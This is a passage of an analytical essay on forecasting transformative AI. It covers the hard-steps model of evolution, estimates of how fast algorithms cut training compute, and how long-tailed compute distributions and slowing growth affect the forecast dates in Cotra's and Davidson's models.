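Evolution therefore can't have passed quickly through hundreds of improbable steps by luck. Carter at first proposed only one or two, because he expected the Earth to stay habitable for 10 billion years in total. Estimates of the remaining habitable time later fell to between 1 and 1.9 billion years, which fits a larger number of steps, and he discussed a higher count in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). But even one step can be hard enough to make intelligence extremely rare, as *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) notes.

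Some luck can also leave no trace in the timing of evolution. Suppose some kind of nervous system evolves easily on most planets and prevents other kinds from replacing it, but very few kinds can develop into a human brain. Most planets would then be limited early on to a kind that can't. Intelligence would be rare, but it would evolve without unusual delay on the few planets that started with the right kind.

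### Evidence from other animals

The selection effect guarantees that people will find intelligence in their own ancestry, but not that they will find it elsewhere, so Shulman and Bostrom look for cases in which it evolved separately. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses still evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. The ancestors of crows split from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors split from ours about 100 million years ago, may be comparable to the great apes in intelligence.

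This is good evidence that evolution can get from a worm-like animal to fairly impressive behaviour without extraordinary luck. It is weaker evidence about human-level intelligence. A crow's brain may work in a way that could never develop much further, just as a chess program can beat people at chess without being a step towards a general reasoner. The lineages also share any luck their common ancestors had. Nervous systems seem to have evolved only once, and the worm-like ancestor may have had some obscure feature that made large brains possible later. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but all use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had.

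No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, so the last part of evolving it could still be hard. But humans may have prevented other species from reaching it by taking over the niche, and all the other human species are extinct. The absence of a second example is therefore only modest evidence of difficulty.

### Whether there were any hard steps

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues 2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025) questions whether evolution involved any hard steps at all. The paper examines five popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, multicellular animals, and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, and they are spaced fairly evenly through Earth's history, as Carter's model predicts.

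An evolutionary event can look unique without being improbable. Other lineages may have achieved the same thing and died out without leaving a trace. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures around 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants acquired theirs. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know about them. The first lineage to succeed may also outcompete later ones, or change the planet in ways that prevent others from repeating what it did. Oxygen from photosynthesis, for example, destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

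Mills and colleagues argue that people arrived late because oxygen built up slowly. People need more than half of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of Earth's history. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and don't claim to have refuted it.

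If they are right, the time available for human intelligence to evolve began about 400 million years ago and has 1.1 billion years left. People therefore appeared a little over a quarter of the way through a 1.5-billion-year period. Appearing that early would be unremarkable if there were no hard steps in this period. It would happen 27% of the time if there was one, but only 7% of the time if there were two. Carter's coincidence would no longer be a reason to think intelligence is rare. But the timing would still be compatible with one very hard step, and because of the selection effect, people still could not conclude that evolution was easy merely because it succeeded.

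Watson replies that the model remains useful if it allows for such delays. Oxygen took about half a billion years to accumulate after oxygen-producing photosynthesis evolved, and complex cells took more than a billion years to transform the planet. Allowing 1.5 billion years for these delays reduces his best estimate from four hard steps to two or three. He counts the emergence of humans as a hard step because he sees no basic reason why a technological species couldn't have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years.

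Telescopes may help to decide between these views. If there were no hard steps, many planets with life should develop oxygen-rich atmospheres, whereas Watson expects such atmospheres to be very rare. Finding many would suggest that photosynthesis was not a hard step, although oxygen can also form without life. We would learn much less from this about how often animals evolve human-level intelligence, the question that matters most for AI.

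### Putting a number on the correction

Erdil worried that the correction might have no limit. If evolution succeeds on one planet in N, and N could be arbitrarily large, then so could the computing power needed to rerun evolution. One reply, which Ahuja and Schmidt attribute to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was that N separate histories are much less useful than one history that lasts N times as long. Each separate history has to repeat steps that a single long history would already have completed.

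In the three-step example, one in a million separate 6-billion-year histories would succeed. A single planet that stayed habitable indefinitely would take an average of 1,660 billion years to complete all three steps, about 280 times as long as one history. Using one long history instead of many separate ones therefore reduces the correction from six orders of magnitude to about two and a half. A developer could get the same reduction without waiting so long by saving the simulated world after each step and running many copies from there, but only if they could recognise when a step had happened.

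Erdil took his rarity figure from Hanson's model of "grabby" civilisations, which expand through space. The model suggests about one such civilisation for every 1e20 planets. With n hard steps, the chance of success by time T grows as Tⁿ, so a good chance takes about 20/n orders of magnitude longer. One hard step gives a correction of 20 orders of magnitude, two give 10, and ten give 2. Ahuja and Schmidt report Erdil's conclusion that the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude, which would put the evolution anchor between 1e41 and 1e47 FLOP. Hanson's plausible range is three to twelve steps, and three steps give a correction of 6.7 orders of magnitude, slightly above Erdil's limit.

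Fewer hard steps therefore mean a larger correction. Watson's estimate of two or three hard steps would imply a correction of about 7 to 10 orders of magnitude, more than Erdil allowed. The formula also treats the steps as equally hard, which gives the smallest correction for a given rarity. If one step accounts for nearly all of the rarity, the correction is close to 20 orders of magnitude however many steps there are. But intelligence may be much more common than civilisations that expand through space, in which case 1e20 is too high.

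When the hard steps happened matters even more. Cotra's estimate starts with the first neurons, and a developer who already has working computers doesn't need to repeat the origin of life or of complex cells. Of the five candidate steps, only the emergence of humans clearly came after neurons. If that step was easy, 1e41 needs no correction, however unlikely the earlier steps were. If it was hard, the correction factor is the average time it would take divided by the 600 million years since neurons appeared. A correction of six orders of magnitude would mean an average of 600 trillion years, and we can't tell from the timing on Earth whether the average is that long or only 6 billion years.

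Erdil suggested that no correction might be needed, because the abilities that matter for general intelligence may all have appeared within the last 10 million years, too quickly for a hard step. He was unsure about this, and the argument has a gap, because in Carter's model a hard step can itself be quick after a long wait. If only apes could have taken the step, the wait was short, which suggests that the step was easy. But the wait may have lasted hundreds of millions of years if many kinds of large-brained animal could have taken it. Shulman and Bostrom conclude more cautiously that there was probably at most one hard step after the human line split from the chimpanzee line.

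Adding six orders of magnitude to the evolution anchor is therefore a poor way to allow for the selection effect. A better way is to estimate the probability that a hard step came after the first neurons, spread that share of the anchor's weight widely above 1e41, and leave the rest where it was. Someone who put this probability at 20% would move a fifth of the weight upwards, perhaps a long way.

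A step that was hard for evolution may still be easy for engineers. Shulman's examples are fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission. He and Bostrom thought that avoiding natural selection's inefficiencies might save 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, which could more than cancel the correction for the selection effect. That effect also doesn't distort the evidence from machine learning. People would have existed whether or not neural networks could learn to write software, so the networks' success is evidence about how hard such abilities are to produce, although they had human writing to learn from.

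## How fast better algorithms lower the requirement

Forecasters lower the compute requirement each year to allow for better algorithms, so a small error in the yearly rate compounds. If one forecaster expects the requirement to fall 1.3-fold a year and another expects threefold, their estimates differ by a factor of 65 after five years and about 4,300 after ten. After twenty years they differ by more than seven orders of magnitude, slightly more than the gap between the medians of Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon anchors.

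Cotra's forecast used roughly the first of these rates. The second is towards the low end of recent estimates.

### Where Cotra's rate came from

Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 classifier. The most efficient 2019 classifier needed 1/44 as much compute as AlexNet, so the requirement halved about every 16 months, or fell by a factor of 1.7 each year. An older survey of six fields was consistent with halving times between 13 and 36 months.

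*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reprints Cotra's reasons for expecting the compute requirement to fall more slowly for a transformative model than for image classifiers. Researchers who worked on image classifiers could directly optimize a simple, well-defined score. Nobody had a transformative model, so nobody could work directly on reducing the compute needed to train one, and improvements would have to carry over from other tasks. Halving the requirement might also take advances in several skills at once, such as vision, language and motor control.

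She therefore chose longer halving times, from two years for the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors to three and a half years for the lifetime anchor. At these rates, the requirement falls by a factor of 1.4 a year at the fastest and 1.2 at the slowest. She also assumed that progress would stop once it had lowered the requirement by a factor of 100 for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, and by a factor of 100,000 for the evolution anchor.

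Slowing the rate explains only part of her error. On a log scale, Hernandez and Brown's figure is about a third of the way from 1.3 to 3, so using it unchanged would still have left her well below 3. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that the choice of target also matters. New algorithms appear to save more compute when the target is harder, because an old algorithm can reach an easy target with somewhat more compute but might need an astronomical amount to reach a hard one. Matching a 2012 classifier was an easy target by 2019, and transformative AI is presumably a hard one.

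### How the forecast has done

In 2025, John Crox published a report card on Davidson's model, which inherited much of Cotra's approach. He compared Davidson's assumed growth in effective compute with Epoch AI's later estimates.

Drawing on this comparison, Alexander writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Algorithms improved threefold a year instead of 1.3-fold, and physical compute grew 3.6-fold instead of the roughly 2.8-fold that the forecasts imply. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and chip prices but made no allowance for longer training runs. Over five years, effective compute would grow about 600-fold at the forecast rate and about 140,000-fold at the actual rate. The gap is even larger in Crox's own summary, which gives about 2.5-fold growth in Davidson's original settings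 and about 12-fold in Epoch's data.

The "actual" rate of improvement in algorithms is a disputed estimate, so the record is firmer evidence about money and chips than about algorithms.

Alexander also writes that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with Epoch's numbers. In Crox's calculation, the growth rates alone move full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034, which is only about half of the shift to 2030. The rest comes from a separate judgement that AI systems of 2024 could already automate around 2.5% of AI research tasks. To fit this, Crox cut the requirement from 1e36 FLOP to 2e32 with 2022 algorithms. Together, the two changes give late 2028, and 2030 is the average across his scenarios, which run from 2026 to 2035. He admits that the 2.5% is hard to ground in data.

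By 2022, Cotra had also moved her own median date from around 2050 to 2040. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives her most recent estimate as "probably somewhere in the 2030s". Only the inputs to her forecast have been tested so far, because none of these years has arrived.

Marius Hobbhahn guessed before most people that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, though he had two more years of data than she did. He also thought her model was overconfident because it treated the rates of algorithmic progress and falling compute prices as single fixed numbers, even though it gave the compute requirement a very wide distribution. The model gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect.

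Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* avoids this problem by using a range of rates. It starts from progress in computer vision, where better algorithms cut the compute requirement by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (80% interval 0.244 to 0.775), or 2.5-fold (about 1.8-fold to 6-fold). After ten years, the ends of the interval differ by more than five orders of magnitude. A separate multiplier allows for progress towards transformative AI being faster or slower than progress in vision. A forecast with a fixed rate leaves out both sources of uncertainty, which matter more the further ahead the forecast extends.

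### Three times a year, or sixty

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical analysis of about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. It assumes that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given time. In fact, those with the most compute often have the best algorithms too, so it is hard to tell which made their models better. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this could cut the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth of its value.

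Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different method. They first combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, which avoids the problem that most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. Then they assumed that

Capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of a model's algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

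To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way, but had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta's LLaMA series. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute requirement fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. Using the LLaMA 2 family alone gives a factor of four, and using LLaMA 3.1 alone gives twenty. A lower k raises the estimate because it attributes more of the improvement to algorithms and makes each unit of that improvement equivalent to more compute. With statistical uncertainty included, the estimates range from no progress to a factor of fifty a year.

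The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. For each of several capability levels, the paper identifies the models that set a new record for reaching that level with the least compute, then fits a line to those records to estimate how fast the compute needed was falling. The median across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by judgement was about 60-fold.

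Lines like these often rest on a handful of models, and a single pair can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI notes that a year of progress at that rate would cut the compute required by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* leaves out proprietary models of unknown size. Its author accepts in the comments that this is a weakness, but would usually expect it to make the estimate too low.

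| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, models with the best algorithms | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| Epoch AI's newsletter, a best guess that includes later stages of training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, expectation for the following year | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

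The disagreement has not narrowed much since. *The Closing Window* (August 2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, still gave the range as 3-fold to 60-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that give 3-fold to 4-fold, but one of these is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure is for catching up to a capability that some model already has. Developers can do this with little compute by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of its training compute. But distillation requires an existing larger model, so it can't reduce the compute needed to reach a capability for the first time. No transformative model exists to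 learn from, so catch-up rates don't apply directly to the requirement for transformative AI. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also found that technical progress has had its largest effects below the frontier, and that the most advanced models improved mainly because developers used more compute.

Better data is another possible explanation. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold yearly progress would imply a gain of about a millionfold. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, it is hard to believe that algorithms alone produced this gain, because the two models are not that different in design. But developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered and artificially generated text aimed at the tasks they care about. If this explains much of the gain, Cotra was right to worry that progress on measurable tasks would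 not fully carry over, even though the rate she chose was too low.

### Whether the gains depend on scale

All these estimates assume that an algorithm that cuts the computing power needed for a small training run by a factor of ten will do the same for a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from the earlier finding that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the inventions responsible.

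They first took a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and removed its newer features one at a time. Most of the features saved less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch to transformers from an older type, the LSTM, together saved a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Inventions they did not test might add up to another factor of ten. The total gain for small models would then be less than a hundredfold, far short of 22,000.

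Then they trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. When they extended the curves to the training runs of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. On a log scale, 88% of this gain came from the switch to transformers and the better balance between model size and data that developers adopted after Chinchilla, both of which help more at larger scales.

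The earlier analysis attributed only about a fifth of the total gain to transformers, with the caveat that this could be too low if transformers also made adding compute more worthwhile. Gundlach and colleagues' larger figure depends on a long extrapolation, since their biggest models had 29 million parameters and their experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short of the runs they describe.

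If they are right, measured progress can continue without any new inventions. Suppose a new algorithm saves a factor of 10 in compute in a run of 1e20 FLOP and a factor of 100 in a run of 1e23 FLOP. As developers using it move from the smaller run to the larger, their efficiency improves tenfold relative to the old algorithm but doesn't change relative to the new one.

This matters most for forecasts in which spending levels off, because they usually assume that algorithms keep improving at the same rate after compute growth slows. If the gains depend on scale, algorithmic progress slows too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case, in which better algorithms help only as long as developers have enough compute to exploit them. With training compute fixed at T, capability can then rise only to T². Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*,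 by a team at the University of Chicago, adds that the biggest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and test.

Developers who are short of compute might still find better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were making their runs larger. If they could no longer do so, they might look for ways to get more out of small runs. Epoch AI offers some support for this, pointing out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Algorithms whose gains depend on larger runs would not explain that improvement.

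### What current runs are worth in 2020 terms

We can compare a recent training run with Cotra's anchors by multiplying its compute by the yearly rate of algorithmic progress once for each year since 2020. Grok 4 used about 5e26 FLOP in 2025. If algorithms improve threefold a year, five years of progress multiply this by 3^5, or 243, which gives about 1e29 FLOP. The table repeats the calculation for other rates and for GPT-6 Astra, assuming it used 1e27 FLOP in 2026.

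| Yearly improvement | Grok 4 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 2e27 | 5e27 |
| 3-fold | 1e29 | 7e29 |
| 6-fold | 4e30 | 5e31 |
| 10-fold | 5e31 | 1e33 |
| 20-fold | 2e33 | 6e34 |

If algorithms improve at Cotra's rate, neither run has reached 1e28, the median of her lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor. If they improve threefold a year, both runs have passed it, and Astra is a little more than a factor of ten below the short-horizon anchor at 1e31. At sixfold a year, Astra has passed the short-horizon anchor too. At twentyfold, it has passed the median of the medium-horizon anchor, 3e34. Cotra gave that anchor the most weight.

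A faster rate therefore brings any given requirement closer, but it also means that developers have already tried much larger amounts of effective compute without producing transformative AI. Someone who believes in twentyfold progress at the frontier should conclude that the lower anchors were probably too low, or that something other than compute is missing. Combining the fastest rate with Cotra's original distribution would be a mistake because it would ignore the evidence from those unsuccessful attempts.

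Her limits on total progress may also be too low. At threefold a year, progress would have reached the hundredfold limit she set for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors in a little over four years, by early 2025. The 22,000-fold gain in language models since 2012 already exceeds her limits for every anchor except evolution, although the gain and the limits are measured from different years, and part of the gain may depend on scale.

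The starting year is uncertain because little in Cotra's argument was specific to 2020. *Open Thread 422* credits this point to a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra thought her distribution could absorb ten years of algorithmic progress, which is about one order of magnitude at 1.3-fold a year but almost five at threefold. If her estimates describe the algorithms of 2010 or 2030, correcting the starting year changes the compute requirement by more than most of the disputes about the brain do.

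### When training compute is no longer one number

The conversion also assumes that a model's ability depends on a single quantity of training compute. This was roughly true when developers spent nearly all of that compute on training models to predict text, but they now add reinforcement learning afterwards. Epoch AI reports that no existing estimate fully captures progress in this later stage, because developers publish too little about how much compute it takes. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, seem to have improved on some maths and science tests by as much as they would have with about ten times more training compute. That is a one-time gain on particular tests, so it does not establish a yearly rate.

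Developers also have to decide which compute to count. When a small model learns from text written by a larger one, its training total usually leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, which makes the small model look very efficient. Counting all of that compute would make it look much less efficient, but that seems unfair if the larger model has other uses.

The training requirement also depends on how much compute the model uses when it runs. A model that thinks for longer can solve harder problems with no extra training, so two people could measure the same model and get different capabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that letting a model think 100 times longer improves it as much as ten times more training compute would. A task that requires 1e30 FLOP of training when the model thinks briefly would then require only 1e29 FLOP when it thinks 100 times longer. A forecast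 of the training requirement therefore has to state how much compute the system may use at run time.

This can distort the measured rate of progress. If newer models think for longer than older ones, a comparison based only on training compute attributes the gains from longer thinking to better algorithms. That is right in a sense, since researchers had to discover how to make long thinking useful, but the extra thinking uses more compute every time the model runs. A training run that uses little compute might therefore produce a system that could do transformative research but would cost too much to run in the numbers needed for a transformative effect.

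## How a long tail changes a forecast of dates

A forecast of dates combines a probability distribution for the compute requirement with a projection of how fast effective compute will grow. If both start from the algorithms of the same year, then

Chance of transformative AI by a given year = share of the requirement distribution at or below that year's effective compute

Effective compute here means that of the largest training run. The chance that transformative AI arrives during one particular year is the share of the distribution that developers pass in that year, which is roughly

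Chance during the year = probability per order of magnitude × orders of magnitude gained that year

Suppose a forecaster gives a 6% chance that training transformative AI requires between 1e33 and 1e34 FLOP. If effective compute grows from 1e33 to 1e34 FLOP in one year, the chance of transformative AI in that year is 6%. If the same growth takes four years, the chance averages 1.5% a year.

Both equations assume that compute is the only obstacle and that developers train the system as soon as they can afford to. In the second equation, the first factor depends on opinions about brains, evolution and scaling curves, and the second depends on budgets, chip factories and research. A long tail of high requirements affects dates through both factors, because developers are likely to reach those requirements only after their spending has levelled off.

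### A worked example

Suppose the requirement is equally likely to fall in each of the ten orders of magnitude above today's largest run, a 10% chance for each. Suppose also that effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, close to the 10.7-fold yearly growth that Alexander reported. The chance of transformative AI then rises by ten percentage points a year, reaching 50% in year 5, 80% in year 8 and 90% in year 9.

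Now suppose growth drops to 0.25 orders of magnitude a year after year 5. This is about what would happen if developers stopped increasing their spending, chips kept improving by 49% a year (0.17 orders of magnitude) and algorithms improved only 1.2-fold a year (0.08). The chance of transformative AI would then rise by only 2.5 percentage points a year. Going from 50% to 80% would still take three orders of magnitude, but that would take 12 years instead of three.

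Suppose the forecaster moves 15% of the probability beyond the ten orders of magnitude. Each order within the range then has 8.5% instead of 10%.

| Assumptions | 10% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth, no tail | year 1 | year 5 | year 8 | year 9 |
| Steady growth, 15% beyond the range | 1.2 | 5.9 | 9.4 | not reached |
| Growth slows after year 5, no tail | 1 | 5 | 17 | 21 |
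| Growth slows, 15% beyond the range | 1.2 | 8.5 | 22.6 | not reached |

The tail alone delays the median date by less than a year, and the slowdown alone doesn't delay it at all. Together they delay it by three and a half years, because the tail pushes the median just past the point where growth slows. The date when the probability reaches 10% hardly changes in any row.

The year when the chance reaches 90% depends on where the forecaster puts the missing 15%. If the forecaster assigns it all to the possibility that no amount of compute would be enough, the chance never rises above 85%. If the forecaster spreads it evenly over the next ten orders of magnitude of compute, the chance reaches 90% in about year 38.

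The forecast depends heavily on when growth slows, and also on how much. Each year earlier that growth slows leaves developers with 0.75 orders of magnitude less effective compute, which takes three years to make up at the slower rate. If growth slowed after year 2 instead of year 5, the median in the version without a tail would move from year 5 to year 14. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year after spending levelled off, effective compute would still grow by 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, and the 80% and 90% points would fall in about years 10 and 11.

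The slowdown also makes uncertainty about dates lopsided. When a reader asked whether another year of data should narrow its forecast, the AI Futures Project replied that it would expect so on average, but that evidence for later dates could widen it. Compute and human labour grow more slowly further into the future, so the same uncertainty about what AI needs covers more years.

### Why averages mislead

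Researchers often describe uncertainty over orders of magnitude with a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the median requirement is 1e32 FLOP and the standard deviation is three orders of magnitude. The requirement then has about a two-thirds chance of being between 1e29 and 1e35 FLOP, and the mean requirement is about 2e42 FLOP, roughly ten orders of magnitude above the median.

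In general, if the standard deviation is s orders of magnitude, then

Orders of magnitude from median to mean = 1.15 × s²

With a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the mean is about one order above the median. With two, it is 4.6 orders above, and with three, 10.4. The gap grows so quickly because a few enormous values dominate the average. In the example, the requirement has only about a one in 3,600 chance of being as high as the mean, so anyone who planned for the mean would be planning for a case that almost certainly won't occur.

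The median compute requirement is safer to use. If a forecaster is sure how fast effective compute will grow, calculating from the median requirement gives the correct median date, though it doesn't show how the probability is spread around that date.

The average date is also undefined if there is any chance that transformative AI never arrives. Anyone who reports one has either left out the cases where it never arrives or assigned them an arbitrary date.

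### What changes as developers pass each level

If developers reach a certain amount of effective compute without producing transformative AI, a forecaster should remove the probability on lower requirements and scale up what remains. If F(C) is the share of the original distribution at or below C, and runs up to C₀ have failed, then

New chance that C is enough = (F(C) − F(C₀)) / (1 − F(C₀))

In the version without a tail or a slowdown, if transformative AI hasn't arrived by year 5, half the original probability has been ruled out. The five remaining orders of magnitude then have a 20% chance each instead of 10%, and the median moves from year 5 to year 7.5. So transformative AI looks more likely to arrive within the next year than it did at any earlier point, even though the median date is later.

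With both the tail and the slowdown, the forecaster's median is initially 8.5 years away. After five years without transformative AI, the chance that the requirement lies beyond the range has risen from 15% to 26%. Each of the remaining five orders of magnitude has about a 15% chance of containing the requirement, but now takes four years to cross. The median is in year 18.5, which is 13.5 years away. So the median can move further away even if the forecaster has made no mistakes.

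When a forecast has a long tail, its predicted date keeps receding as long as transformative AI does not arrive. If transformative AI had arrived early, nobody would have revised the date. Critics often treat a receding date as a sign that the forecaster is unreliable, but it is evidence against the forecaster only if it recedes faster than the original distribution implied, or if developers pass most of the forecast range of computing power without success.

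The update also assumes that the runs fell short only because they lacked compute. If they may have fallen short for another reason, the forecaster should remove only part of the probability on lower compute requirements.

### The tail in Cotra's forecast

Cotra gave a 10% probability that training transformative AI would take more computing power than her evolution anchor, and she counted that case as no transformative AI this century. Her forecast for 2100 therefore can't exceed 90%, however fast chips and algorithms improve. It reaches about 78%, and the other 12 percentage points come from requirements within her range that developers still couldn't afford by 2100.

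The next table shows roughly how her forecast would differ if she had put a different probability above the anchor and scaled the rest of her distribution to fit. It interpolates between three points: her published dates for a 10% chance (2031) and a 50% chance (2052), and her figure for 2100.

| Probability above the evolution anchor | 10% chance | 50% chance | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
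| 0% | about 2030 | about 2049 | 87% |
| 10% (Cotra) | 2031 | 2052 | 78% |
| 25% | about 2032 | 2060s | 65% |
| 50% | about 2035 | after 2100 | 43% |

Raising the figure from 10% to 25%, which Cotra also thought defensible, would delay the median date by a decade or more, but would delay the date by which transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving by only about a year. The dispute about evolution therefore has little bearing on whether to prepare for transformative AI by the early 2030s, although it matters for estimating the median.

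Her assumption that such high requirements rule out transformative AI this century makes the forecast only a little less accurate, since on her projections even the evolution anchor doesn't give a 50% chance of transformative AI until about 2090. The assumption would matter more in a forecast with faster algorithmic progress, or without her limits on how far algorithms and hardware can improve.

### The tail in Davidson's simulation

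In Davidson's model, spending on research speeds up improvements in chips and algorithms, and AI that can do part of the research speeds them up further. He runs the model many times, each time drawing the inputs from distributions that express his uncertainty. The median requirement for AGI in these runs is about 1e36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms.

The simulation gives an 89% chance that AI could automate all cognitive work by 2100. The chance reaches 10% in 2029, 20% in 2032, 50% in 2043 and 80% in 2070. It therefore takes about 11 years to rise from 20% to 50%, and about 27 more to reach 80%. The distribution has the same lopsided shape as the worked example, for similar reasons.

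The simulation also reports an average date of 2051 for full automation, which has the problem described above. Judging from the percentiles, it seems to count the 11% of runs that had not reached full automation by 2100 as reaching it in that year. Counting them as reaching it in 2200 would move the average to 2062 without changing the forecast before 2100.

Some of the inputs are out of date. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2022, a run of 1e27 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 8e28 in 2022 terms, which is about seven orders of magnitude short of 1e36. If that figure grows tenfold a year, developers would reach 1e36 in about 2033, ten years before the simulation's median date.

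Lowering the requirement has an even larger effect. In a comment on *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo replaced Davidson's 1e36 FLOP with his own median of 3e29. He also assumed faster returns to software research and a smaller gap between partial and full automation. In the model, AI then improved explosively by mid-2028. He had earlier gone through Cotra's model in the same way and found that the biggest cause of the difference between their dates was how each of them distributed probability over possible requirements.

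Another commenter guessed that most safety researchers would put the requirement between 1e29 and 1e33, and complained that Davidson's default settings were wrong in the tails. Someone else thought that safety researchers might be wrong, partly because of selection effects. Someone replying agreed that such effects push the field towards early dates, but argued that the wider world has the opposite bias, since people don't want to sound like cranks.

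If AI speeds up AI research, very late dates become less likely, even though high compute requirements remain as likely as before. Davidson expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year, and possibly a hundredfold, once AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks. In the second equation, that is growth of between 0.7 and two orders of magnitude a year. He argued that AGI could fail to arrive by 2060 only if, by 2040, developers still had no system that could bring in the money or do the research needed to reach AGI within another two decades. A high requirement leads to a very late date mainly if growth in effective compute slows before AI can do much of the research.

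The strength of this feedback is uncertain. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, the rate at which AI can automate research and the limit on how far it can do so "dominate the output" of Davidson's model. Adding the feedback therefore makes the model more realistic without making the dates more certain.

### When growth in compute may slow

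Several analyses from 2025 and 2026 forecast that growth in compute will slow around the end of the decade. They differ on the cause and on how much the slowdown would delay AI.

The most basic reason is that the leading developers can't take a growing share of the world's chips forever. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the computing power of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, and the world's about threefold. If two companies start with 20% of the total and grow fourfold a year while the total grows threefold, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five.

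After that, they can grow only as fast as the world's total supply. Epoch AI calculates that the industry would then have to more than double its spending every year to sustain fourfold growth, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That would be possible only if AI were already making the economy grow much faster. Some growth would continue even at constant spending, because developers would keep adding chips and the chips would keep improving.

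Building enough capacity also takes longer at larger scales, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued in September 2025. A developer can rent a few hundred chips almost immediately, but a data centre takes one or two years to build and a new chip factory takes four or five. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once, so they fund it in stages and check at each stage whether the last one made money. The analysis estimates that every tenfold increase in a developer's computing power adds about a year to the wait. Together, these delays would move the first trillion-dollar cluster of chips from around 2030 to around 2035.

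This slowdown would affect total compute before it affects training runs, because a developer can give a larger share of its chips to training. Epoch AI thought that this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two. The waits might also be shorter. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and investors might be able to use future benchmarks to predict returns without waiting for each product.

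Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what a slowdown would do to METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that developers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. Let g be the yearly growth rate of both training and experimental compute. If ideas get harder to find as the field advances, algorithms eventually improve at a rate proportional to g, say k × g. If the time horizon rises by m per cent for each 1% increase in effective compute, then

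Growth rate of the time horizon = m × (1 + k) × g

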